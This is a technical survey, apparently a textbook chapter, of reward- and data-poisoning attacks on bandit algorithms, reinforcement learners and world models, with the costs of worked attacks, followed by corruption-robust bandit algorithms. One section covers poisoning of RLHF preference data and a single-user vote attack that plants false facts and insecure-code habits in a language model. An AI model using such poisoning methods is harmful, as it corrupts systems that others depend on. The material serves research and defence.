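Suppose arm 1 has a mean reward of 1, the target arm has a mean reward of 0, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every true reward equal its arm's mean.

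The attacker doesn't interfere while UCB tries each arm once. In round 3, UCB returns to arm 1. Since β(1) is 0.31 and Δ₀ is 0.1, the attacker has to bring arm 1's average down to −0.725. The first reward was 1, so the second has to be −2.45, which makes α 3.45.

Arm 1's index is now −0.725 + 0.3√(log t / 2), which stays below the target's until about round 130,000, so the attacker has nothing to do before then. But by then 2β(N_K) has shrunk to 0.004, and the rule only keeps arm 1's average at about −0.1. UCB then pulls arm 1 about 90 times in a row before the bonus is small enough, which raises the total cost to about 100.

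With Δ₀ = 0.5, the first change is 4.25 instead of 3.45, and this single altered reward keeps UCB from returning to arm 1 for more than a trillion rounds. Jun and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation of ten million rounds, where UCB pulled the target arm in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it pulled that arm 156 times.

That single reward is also 42 standard deviations below arm 1's mean, so almost any check would catch it. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) reports that a purpose-built test easily detects the earlier attacks on both algorithms.

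### How little an attack can cost

An attacker who knows T in advance can choose Δ₀ in proportion to σ√(log T), which reduces the part of the cost that grows with T to order Kσ√(log T). The attack in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) achieves nearly the same without knowing T. Its margin, 3σ exp(Nᵢ), grows each time the learner pulls arm i. UCB pulls the arm again only while √(log t / Nᵢ) exceeds exp(Nᵢ), which limits the number of pulls per arm to about ½ log log T, or about 1.4 for ten million rounds.

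Zuo also proves that the total change a successful attack on UCB makes to the rewards must grow at least as fast as √(log T). The theorem covers two arms with normally distributed rewards, means that differ by Δ, and a large enough T. If the total change is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 UCB still pulls the better arm in more than 1/26 of all rounds. In the example above, with ten million rounds, this threshold is only 0.09, far below the total change made by the actual attack, so the theorem is useful for the rate of growth but not for estimating the total change a particular attack needs.

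The same rate applies to Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest value. Attacks on epsilon-greedy with its usual exploration rate require a larger total change to the rewards, of order log T, because the algorithm explores at random whatever the arms' averages are, and the attacker has to cancel the true reward from each exploration.

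### Attacking an unknown algorithm

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm. The attacker keeps its own averages of the true rewards. When the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker subtracts

α = max(0, μ̂ᵢ − μ̂_K + β(Nᵢ) + β(N_K)),

which is a cautious estimate of how much better arm i is than the target. The theorem assumes a learner whose regret is of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ. It concludes that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner pulls the target in T − o(T) rounds at a cost of order log T. In simulations, the attack cost much more against UCB than the one designed for UCB.

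The proof relies on the learner's regret guarantee, which normally assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. The altered rewards violate this assumption because the attacker's estimates change as data arrive. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) point out this weakness and avoid it by replacing every reward from a non-target arm with zero-mean random noise. If the target's true mean reward is above zero, the target is then the best arm in an ordinary bandit problem, so any algorithm with sublinear regret must come to choose it almost every time.

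Algorithms that guarantee low regret for arbitrary reward sequences are no safer. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any of them choose a target arm in T − o(T) of T rounds while changing the rewards by a total of o(T).

### Bandits that know something about the user

A contextual bandit receives a list of features x, such as a visitor's browsing history, before it chooses an arm. In the linear version, arm a has an expected reward of θₐᵀx. LinUCB estimates each θₐ by regression and adds a bonus, as UCB does.

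Garcelon and colleagues' reward attack also works here, provided that the target's expected reward is positive for every user. They also study an attacker who can alter the features but not the rewards. When LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies x by a large number. Suppose an arm has a single weight of 0.8 and the user's feature is 1. If the attacker reports 10 instead, the learner receives a reward of 0.8 for a feature of 10 and estimates the weight as 0.08. Multiplying x scales every arm's index equally, so the attack changes the learner's estimate but not its current choice.

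The proof applies only to LinUCB. The attacker must be able to predict each choice and enlarge the features without exceeding the learner's size limit, and must know a lower limit on the target's reward. The proven bound on the attack cost grows with the cube of log T. In tests where 30% of the arms were targets, the attack raised LinUCB's share of target pulls from 27–31% to at least 98% on three data sets. Against a contextual version of Thompson sampling, it worked on the two real data sets but barely worked on the synthetic one, where the share rose from 27% to 31%.

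An attacker who controls only one user's device can sometimes decide what the learner shows that user by altering the user's features. This is possible if, for some feature vector, the learner's optimistic estimate for a target arm is higher than for every other arm. In the tests, solving for the smallest change that achieves this made LinUCB choose the target on at least 88% of that user's visits. The attacker has to alter the features again at each visit, so the total alteration grows in proportion to the number of visits.

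In some linear bandits, the arms share a single weight vector θ and differ only in their features. Lowering one arm's rewards can then also lower the learner's estimate for the target. For example, if one arm's features are exactly twice the target's, its predicted reward is always twice the target's, so the target cannot look better than that arm as long as the target's own reward is positive. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) shows that an attack is possible exactly when the attacker can make the other arms look worse by changing θ in directions that don't affect the target's reward. Ordinary bandits always satisfy this condition because their arms share no parameters.

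If the learner updates only periodically, for example overnight, the attacker can also alter the records between updates. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) uses convex optimisation to find small changes to logged rewards that make the learner pick the attacker's target arm for a target user. Liu and Shroff do the same for ordinary bandits, but their constraints cover only the first choice after the update.

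### Rewards with a floor

Clicks are 0 or 1 and ratings usually run from 1 to 5, so an attacker cannot send a reward of −3.25. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) study a UCB algorithm with rewards between 0 and 1 and a bonus of √(8 log t / Nᵢ). They prove that once t is large enough, this learner has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times, whatever rewards it has seen. The average rewards also stay between 0 and 1, so the bonus of a neglected arm eventually outweighs any difference between them.

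As a result, an attacker whose total changes grow more slowly than log T cannot make this learner's regret grow in proportion to T. Zuo's attack needs a smaller total change, but it does not contradict this result because it relies on individual changes of unlimited size.

The simplest attack with bounded rewards sets every reward from a non-target arm to 0. Against algorithms with the best possible regret, it needs at most on the order of (K − 1) log T / μ_K² changes. The cost therefore depends heavily on how far the target's mean is above the floor. Ignoring chance variation, the index formula gives the following numbers for two arms and a million rounds:

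| Target's true mean | Rounds in which the attacker must intervene |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 420 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 30,000 |
| 0 | 500,000 |

When the target's mean is 0, both arms look equally bad and the learner splits its time between them. The same calculation explains why the step-by-step attack needed so many interventions in the earlier film-rating test. For ten films and a target that users rated positively only 1.6% of the time, it gives 480,000 interventions.

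All these attackers see the learner's choice before they act. An attacker who had to commit beforehand would have to prepare lower rewards for the other arms in every round, including rounds in which the learner pulls the target arm. If every prepared change counts, the total change is proportional to T. Some robust algorithms rely on the attacker having to commit beforehand to limit the damage.

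### Adding fake ratings

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that the attacker usually assumed is unrealistic. Someone who wants a restaurant app to recommend a particular restaurant cannot rewrite thousands of real customers' reviews, but can register fake accounts and review any restaurant at any time. The attacker they study therefore leaves real feedback unchanged and adds fake records with valid rewards.

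Against UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has pulled a rival arm N = log T / δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a setting of the attack. It then adds enough records with the lowest reward, r_min, to bring the arm's average down to a level

ℓ = μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σδ₀.

This takes N(μ̂ᵢ − ℓ)/(ℓ − r_min) records. If N is 346, the arm's average is 0.8, ℓ is 0.2 and the lowest reward is 0, the attacker needs 1,038 fake zeros. With high probability, UCB then doesn't return to the arm before round T. The attacker again needs on the order of log T fake records for each arm.

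In a test on film ratings with ten arms and a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time. This agrees with the formula, since 346 pulls of each of the nine rivals make up about 0.3% of a million. Splitting the fake ratings into batches of at most ten per film, with pauses in between, worked equally well. Adding the same fake ratings at random times raised the target's share to only 0.02%, probably because the learner had by then collected far more real ratings of the films it chose most.

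The theorem requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest reward by more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀. With the test's settings, this margin is 5.7, which is impossible for ratings of 0 or 1. The paper offers a weaker condition that must hold only when the attacker adds the records. But the attack still requires ℓ to be above the lowest reward, which with these settings rules out any target whose mean is below 0.3.

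The one-shot attack that Zeng and colleagues describe in *Beyond Reward Suppression* removes this restriction by also adding top ratings for the target, much as some Amazon sellers have paid for five-star reviews. Suppose the target's true mean is at the floor and the attacker wants to keep its average ρ above that. Up to T real ratings will dilute the fake ones, so this takes about Tρ/R top ratings, where R is the range of the scale. Each rival needs about 9σ² log T / ρ² bottom ratings before its bonus is small enough. The total is

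Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ².

At the minimum, the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the fake ratings go to the target. In this attack's film-rating test, the best ρ is about 0.08. Raising the target's average is practical here because the best ρ shrinks as T grows, so the total number of fake ratings grows more slowly than T.

Both papers assume that the learner trusts every record, and the 2026 bounds also assume that it starts with only a few real ratings per arm. A more important assumption is that real feedback comes only from the arms the learner chooses, but on many platforms users also find and rate items on their own. Zeng and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that if such ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ones in proportion to T.

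## Changing what a reinforcement learner experiences

A bandit's choice affects only its next reward, while a reinforcement learner's choice also affects the state s in which it chooses next, such as a robot's position. In each step, the learner takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Its policy specifies an action for each state, and the best policy earns the most reward in the long run, usually discounted by a factor γ as before.

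Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Q-learning works like the averaging learner with learning rate α, except that the number it averages includes another of its own estimates. A false reward therefore first changes the estimate for the action that earned it, and later the estimates for actions that lead to the state where that action was taken. Adding δ to every reward raises a bandit's averages by δ, but in a task without an end it raises Q-learning's estimates by δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9, that is 10δ.

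### Rewriting a stored log

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied the one-shot case. The learner has a log of past steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates the average rewards R and the transition probabilities P from the log, then computes the best policy for them. The attacker knows the log and the method, and may change any reward but nothing else. The goal is to make a target policy π† optimal with the smallest total change, subject to

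Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a,

where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)).

The margin ε rules out ties. The second line assumes that the learner follows the target policy after its first action, which the first line guarantees. This assumption removes the maximum from the equation and makes every constraint linear, so the problem is convex and a standard solver finds the true optimum. A solution exists if the log contains every action in every state.

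Suppose there are two states, and in each one staying gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Staying is then worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with ε = 1. If the log has one entry for each action in each state, the attack with the smallest squared change swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. This changes each of the four rewards by 1. Subtracting 1 from all four would be a change of the same size, but staying would still be best.

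In a grid-world test, the learner normally went around cells that each carried a penalty of 10. An attacker who minimised the sum of absolute reward changes redirected it by raising a single reward, for an action at the goal, by 3.27. The learner expected to collect this reward at every step after reaching the goal, so it took a faster route there through two of the penalty cells. The change would not have affected a learner that treated reaching the goal as the end of the task.

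The attack also worked on a simulated vehicle whose controller learned from 400 logged steps. The average reward had a magnitude of about 5, and changing ten rewards by about 0.5 each moved the vehicle's destination by one unit. The controller fits one formula to all the rewards, so a few well-placed changes can shift the whole fit.

### How large each change must be

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) moved the attack online in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker sits between the environment and a Q-learner, sees every step and the learner's current estimates, and adds a number between −Δ and Δ to each reward. It tries to minimise the number of steps at which the learner's estimates disagree with the target policy, with no penalty for the total change to the rewards.

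Let D be the largest amount by which the best action beats the target action in any state the attacker cares about. Zhang and colleagues prove two limits:

- If Δ is below ½(1 − γ)D, no attack can make the learner follow the target policy permanently.
- If Δ is above ½(1 + γ)D, a fixed attack can. Its change to each reward depends only on the state and the action, not on what the learner has learned.

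The first limit holds because, in the long run, an attacker cannot move any estimate more than Δ/(1 − γ) from its true value. The proof of the second limit raises the values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers those of the other actions in the same states by the same amount, and then finds the rewards that produce these values. None of these rewards differs from the original by more than Δ. Both proofs assume a suitably shrinking learning rate and a learner that keeps trying every action. The second limit is 19 times the first for γ = 0.9 and 199 times for γ = 0.99.

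The paper's running example is a row of five cells with a goal at the right end. Each move earns a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. The attacker wants the learner to bump into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell, and to walk right everywhere else. In the leftmost cell, walking right is worth 0.385, and bumping once before walking right is worth 0.247. The two limits are therefore 0.0069 and 0.132.

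The exact limit for this example lies between them. Bumping forever can be worth at most (Δ − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 10Δ − 1. Walking right is still worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ if the attacker lowers every reward on the way by Δ. Bumping is therefore worth more only if Δ is above about 0.103, whether or not the attack adapts to the learner. In the paper's tests, attacks with a cap of 0.1 kept the learner on target for most of 100,000 steps, but probably only temporarily.

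Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action beats the others by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise both limits tenfold, but it would not help against an attacker who can send any valid reward, because the attacker's range would grow tenfold too.

### Leading the learner to the right place

A fixed attack can be extremely slow because the learner has to reach a state before the attacker can teach it what to do there. In the row of cells, the target policy is to walk right almost everywhere. A learner that follows this policy but acts at random 10% of the time has a 0.05 probability of stepping left. If it starts beside the goal, it takes 20 steps on average to get one cell further left for the first time, another 400 to reach the next cell, and another 7,620 to reach the wall. If the row were one cell longer, reaching the wall would take about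 145,000 more steps.

The adaptive attack avoids this wait by first teaching the learner to walk left. Whenever the learner takes an action, the attacker changes the reward just enough to make that action rank above the alternatives if it is the one the attacker wants, or below the wanted action if it isn't. Once the learner reaches the wall, the attacker teaches it to bump into the wall. The attacker then teaches the wanted actions in the remaining cells from left to right, without disturbing what the learner has already learned. The order matters because a learner that already walks right from the second cell would hardly ever reach the first.

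Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of steps this method needs. In grid worlds, the limit is polynomial in the number of states, but it also contains the factor (A/ε)ᵏ for A actions, k target states and a probability ε of acting at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies this factor by 20, so the result is useful only for a few target states. They also prove an exponential upper limit for the fixed attack, but this doesn't by itself show that every fixed attack is slow. The waiting time above is stronger evidence, as is a test on rows of 3 to 12 cells, in which the steps needed by the best fixed attack they found grew roughly exponentially, while those needed by the adaptive attack grew linearly.

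On the five-cell row, the results over 100,000 steps were:

| Attack | Cap on each change | Steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 30 |
| Adaptive, improved by reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

Raising the cap helped fixed attacks only a little, so the different caps don't explain the gap. But with a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones.

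The learner's high learning rate of 0.9 also made the attack easy, because each visit replaced nine tenths of an estimate. With a rate of 0.01, the attacker would need a change about 90 times as large to reverse the ranking of two actions in a single visit.

The improved attack used TD3, a successor of the DDPG method described earlier. TD3 alone did not teach all the target actions in any of four tests, apparently because it rarely found the remote target states. Starting TD3 from the hand-built attack solved this. On a 100-cell grid with one of the two target policies, the combination cut the time from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

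### Changing where actions lead

An attacker may be able to change the next state instead of the reward. In inventory management, for instance, supply and demand determine the next state, so an attacker who can influence either can change the result of an order. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) analysed both kinds of attack on learners that maximise their long-run average reward. In this analysis, the attacker knows the environment but not the learning algorithm.

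With no limit on the changes, an attacker can always make the target policy optimal by altering rewards, but not always by altering transitions. In the two-state example, staying gives a reward of 1 in both states, so no change to where the actions lead can make moving better than staying. A transition attack can work only if some states are better than others. Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that makes the unwanted actions lead more often to the state with the lowest expected future reward.

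Like the attacks on bandits, their online attacks leave the rewards and transitions of the target actions alone, so a successful attacker rarely has to intervene. For reward attacks, the smallest sufficient cut to the reward of another action a in state s is

(ρ′ − ρ + ε)/μ, or zero if this is negative.

Here ρ is the average reward of the target policy, ρ′ is the average reward of the policy that differs only by taking action a in state s, and μ is the share of time the second policy spends in s. Checking these single changes is enough, so 100 states and two actions require 100 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

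Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on a four-state environment with UCRL, a learner that explores optimistically like UCB. The attacks made the learner adopt the target policy, while the average manipulation per step fell towards zero. Attacks that could also alter the target actions needed smaller changes to the environment, but their total manipulation grew in proportion to time.

The row of cells shows the same trade-off. If the attacker doesn't change the reward for bumping, bumping forever is worth −1, so the attacker must lower the reward for walking away from the wall by more than 1.385. If the attacker changes the reward for bumping too, changes of just over 0.103 are enough, but it must then change the reward at every bump.

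In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of an earlier paper, the attacker can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

### When shared features protect the learner

Reward attacks are guaranteed to work only when every action in every state has its own separate reward. Larger problems usually describe states and actions by features, so their rewards share parameters, which constrains the attacker as it does in linear bandits. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for problems in which both rewards and transitions are linear in the features. The test searches for reward parameters of limited size that leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and maximise the margin by which these actions beat all others in every state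 the target policy visits.

If the largest possible margin is positive, the attacker can impose the target policy on any low-regret learner at a total cost that grows less than linearly with time. If that margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learner with no special defence resists every attack whose cost grows that slowly.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues then trained neural networks to find approximately linear features for three simulated control tasks. For each task, they examined 100 cases where the test predicted that the attack would succeed and 100 where it predicted failure. The attacker reached its goal in 97 to 100% of the cases where success was predicted, and failed in 88 to 93% of the others. But the same task could be judged vulnerable in one run and robust in another, because the networks learned different features each time. A favourable verdict therefore applies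 only to the features learned in that run.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learners replace the table of estimates with neural networks. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on a deep Q-network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart. It was still training, but only in its last layer, to keep the attacker's problem small. The attack learned with TD3 ruined the network's performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward, which turns the usual +1 for staying upright into a small penalty.

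An attacker can poison a reinforcement learner without seeing inside its network. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. The attacker made several standard algorithms learn poor policies on control and simulated robot tasks by corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps. For learners that train on stored data, the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a black-box method called the Policy Contrast Attack, which alters rewards to make good behaviour in the data set look bad and bad behaviour look good.

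### Poisoning a learned world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use its predictions for model predictive control. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack such an agent when its owner fine-tunes the world model on new recordings. The model has already trained on a million clean steps. The attacker changes only the recorded next states, in at most 10% of the 5,000 new steps.

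The attacker first searches for a slightly wrong world model that makes the planner choose badly. The attacker then picks the recorded steps that disagree most with this model and adjusts their next states so that the training gradient points towards it. A penalty makes the changes less conspicuous by keeping each one close in size to the original model's prediction error on that step.

The table gives the average total reward on six of the twelve tasks. The last column is for an attacker who could install the wrong model directly.

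| Task | No attack | Random changes | Optimised poison | Wrong model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

The optimised poison reduced the reward by 4 to 25% on each of the twelve tasks. On two of them, pushing and stacking cubes, random changes did more harm. These results come from settings that favour stealth, and the attack generally did more damage when Hu and colleagues relaxed the penalty.

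Hu and colleagues tested defences before, during and after fine-tuning. On the pushing task, a cumulative-sum test on prediction errors caught 40% of the poisoned recordings when the penalty was weak, with 6% false alarms. At the stealthier setting it caught 8%, and overall it distinguished poisoned from clean recordings at close to chance level. During training, discarding the 20% of steps with the largest errors made the attack on the walking humanoid more harmful. They suspect that this filter removed clean data instead of poisoned data.

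Both defences measured errors with the original world model, which the attacker had also used to disguise the poison. A defender with a separately trained model might catch more of it. The poisoned model's own errors were easier to see once the agent was running, rising from 8% to 17% of the size of the state on the pushing task. By then the agent is already acting on bad plans, so it would be safer to check for these errors during a trial run in a simulator.

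The attacker in the main tests knows the victim's weights and edits the network's internal encoding of each state, not the raw sensor data. In a continuous recording, each state belongs to two consecutive steps, so an altered state must be the same in both, as in Digge and colleagues' attack on controllers. With this restriction and 5% of the steps altered, the humanoid's walking reward still fell to 784. Each test covers a single round of fine-tuning, although Hu and colleagues describe owners who repeat it periodically, which would let an attacker poison sequentially.

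### Learning from users' feedback

Language models that train on human feedback often learn from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. An attacker can poison the ratings used to train the reward model. The 2025 survey describes one such attack, RankPoison, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the one-shot case, in which the preferences are already stored. The certificates that Bose and colleagues computed for chatbot ratings cover only the reward model trained on those ratings, not the chatbot that would later train on that model's scores.

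An attacker may need only an ordinary account to attack a model that keeps training on its users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single user can change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. A language model's answers vary at random, so the attacker prompts it until it gives the wanted answer, then rewards that answer with votes. Hillel and colleagues used this method to insert false facts and fake financial news, and to make the model write less secure code.

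A user attacking a language model chooses the prompt as well as the reward, so one message can put the model in the state where the user wants to change its behavior. An attacker of a Q-learner has to steer the learner to that state.

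## Learners that tolerate a limited amount of corruption

Attacks on bandits succeed because standard algorithms treat every reward as genuine. Robust algorithms allow for an attacker who has changed some of the rewards, and their guarantees bound the regret in terms of the total change, called the corruption budget C.

### When the attacker moves

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the standard model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each round has four steps:

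1. The learner gives each arm a probability.
2. Every arm draws its true reward.
3. The attacker sees the probabilities, the true rewards and the history, and may change any arm's reward.
4. The learner draws an arm and sees that arm's reward, changed or not.

If rₜ(a) is the true reward of arm a and r̃ₜ(a) the changed one, the budget is

C = Σ max over a of |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|, summed over all rounds.

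A round in which the attacker lowers one arm's reward by 0.6 and raises another's by 0.3 therefore adds 0.6 to C.

When the attacker sees the learner's choice before changing rewards, as in the earlier attacks, the budget counts only changes to the chosen arm's reward. Seeing the choice first matters only if the learner chooses at random. The history determines UCB's choice, so an attacker can predict it, and the log T attack works either way.

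Regret can be measured on the true rewards or the corrupted ones, and the two measures differ by at most 2C. With fake clicks or fake reviews, the true rewards are what matter, so regret here means regret on true rewards unless stated otherwise.

### Fast or safe

On clean data, UCB has regret of order Σ log T / Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the gap between the mean rewards of the best arm and arm i. It achieves this by nearly abandoning a bad arm after about log T / Δᵢ² pulls, so a few false early rewards can make it abandon the best arm. Elimination algorithms are even more fragile because they permanently drop an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's.

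Adversarial algorithms such as Exp3 choose arms at random, favouring those that have done well. The best of them have regret of order √(KT) for any sequence of rewards, including one an attacker has changed. Their regret on the true rewards is therefore at most about √(KT) + 2C, with no special defence. However, they learn slowly on clean data. For ten arms, gaps of 0.2 and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,160, while UCB's regret formula gives about 620.

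A learner that knows C can make elimination safe by widening its confidence intervals. After N pulls of an arm, the attacker can shift the arm's average reward by at most C/N, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/N to the usual half-width of √(log(2KT/δ)/N). Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) sharpened the analysis in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* and proved regret of order Σ log T / Δᵢ + KC, even if the attacker sees each choice before attacking. But the wider intervals slow the learner down even when nobody attacks.

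### Layers that learn at different speeds

When C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm in parallel. In each round, the learner uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). If the attacker must choose the corruption before this draw, most of it falls in rounds that don't use a given copy with a large ℓ. For example, the learner uses copy 10 in about one round in 1,024, so if C is 1,000, that copy receives about one unit of corruption, which its slightly wider intervals can absorb.

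When a copy eliminates an arm, all faster copies eliminate it too. If a fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays an arm from the fastest copy that still has some.

Until the slow copy has reached its verdict, the fast ones may keep choosing a bad arm. This wait multiplies the regret by C:

Σ (KC + log T) log(KT) / Δᵢ.

Copy 10 needs roughly 345 pulls of each of the ten arms when the gaps are 0.2. It makes one pull per 1,024 rounds, so this takes 3.5 million rounds.

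### Epochs that never quite drop an arm

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of increasing length:

1. Set every arm's estimated gap to 1.
2. Plan λ/(estimated gap)² pulls of each arm, where λ is a constant that grows slowly with K and T.
3. Carry out the epoch, choosing arms at random in these proportions.
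4. Estimate the gaps again from this epoch's rewards alone, never going below 2^(−m) in epoch m, and return to step 2.

The learner still pulls an arm that looks bad a few times in every epoch, so the best arm can recover from corrupted estimates. Corruption in one epoch mainly distorts the next, because the learner discards the old estimates after that. Pulling the arms in random order also spreads the corruption over them in proportion to their pulls. The expected regret is of order KC + Σ log²(KT) / Δᵢ.

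The factor K arises because the attacker can change the epoch lengths. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the attacker sets the best arm's rewards to 0 for one long epoch. All arms then look equally good, so the next epoch is about K times as long and gives each bad arm about C pulls. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) prevents this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Its algorithm, BARBAT, gives the spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch.

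### One formula for clean and corrupted data

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, use neither layers nor epochs. Their learner keeps an estimated total loss L̂ᵢ for each arm, where the loss is 1 minus the reward. When it picks arm i, which it does with probability wᵢ, it adds the observed loss divided by wᵢ. Dividing by wᵢ makes up for the rounds in which it didn't pick the arm. The next probabilities are

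wᵢ = 4 / (η(L̂ᵢ − x))², with η = 2/√t,

where x is the number that makes them add up to 1. These probabilities minimise Σ wᵢL̂ᵢ − (4/η) Σ √wᵢ. The second term, a form of Tsallis entropy, favours spreading the choices over several arms.

On clean data, a bad arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δᵢt, so the learner picks it with probability about 1/(Δᵢ²t). If the gap Δᵢ is 0.2, then after a million rounds the learner still picks the bad arm about once every 40,000 rounds. Over T rounds, these probabilities add up to about log T / Δᵢ² pulls, as with UCB.

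An attacker who commits before each choice can shift the difference between two arms' totals by at most 2C on average. Honest rewards close a gap of that size in about 2C/Δᵢ rounds, which suggests a loss of order C. Zimmert and Seldin prove that the regret on the changed rewards is of order

Σ log T / Δᵢ + √(C Σ log T / Δᵢ),

without the learner knowing C or T. Regret on the true rewards can be up to 2C higher. The proof needs a single best arm, although their experiments suggest that the algorithm does not. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, later reduced the logarithmic factors.

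### The bounds in numbers

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their improvement with gaps of √(K/T). With gaps that small, even choosing a wrong arm in every round gives a regret of only √(KT), so the example can't show much benefit. The table uses ten arms, gaps of 0.2 and a million rounds, where the largest possible regret is 200,000, and sets all constant factors to 1.

| Algorithm | How C enters | C = 0 | C = 10 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
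|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial algorithms | Added | 3,160 | 3,180 | 5,160 | 23,200 |
| Parallel layers | Multiplied | 10,000 | 82,600 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| BARBAR | Added, times K | 11,700 | 11,800 | 21,700 | 111,700 |
| Tsallis-INF | Added | 620 | 720 | 3,410 | 23,100 |

Tsallis-INF has an advantage when corruption is low. At C = 10,000, the 2C term dominates, and an ordinary adversarial algorithm has about the same guarantee.

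With the true constants included, Tsallis-INF's expected regret is guaranteed to be at most about 3,100 on clean data and 7,100 at C = 1,000. BARBAR's published λ is 1,024 times a logarithm, or about 12,300 here for a 1% chance of failure. Its first two epochs take about 613,000 rounds, and its third would take almost two million. It gives every arm equal weight in all three, so as published it would learn nothing useful within the million rounds and would lose about 180,000. Anyone using it would have to choose a much smaller λ, which the proof doesn't cover.

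### Why some loss is unavoidable

Gupta and colleagues give a simple proof that every algorithm, even one that knows C, can lose an amount of order C. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so the corruption totals C on average. The arms look identical during these rounds, so the learner picks the wrong one about half the time and loses about C in true rewards.

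*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves matching upper and lower bounds that grow only with √C for learners that see every option's loss, and a nearly matching lower bound for bandits. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Ito counts the losses after the attacker changes them. In the coin-toss example, a learner that picks the zero arm collects a reward of 1 whenever the attacker swaps, which offsets its losses in the other rounds.

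An attacker who sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward can force a loss of order KC. Wang and colleagues consider K arms, only one of which gives a reward, a small amount ε. Whenever the learner pulls that arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0, which a budget of C allows C/ε times. The learner therefore has to pull a typical arm more than C/ε times to find the rewarding one. Trying half the arms that often takes KC/(2ε) rounds, and each round spent on an arm with no reward loses ε, so the total loss is about KC/2.

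### How this fits with cheap attacks

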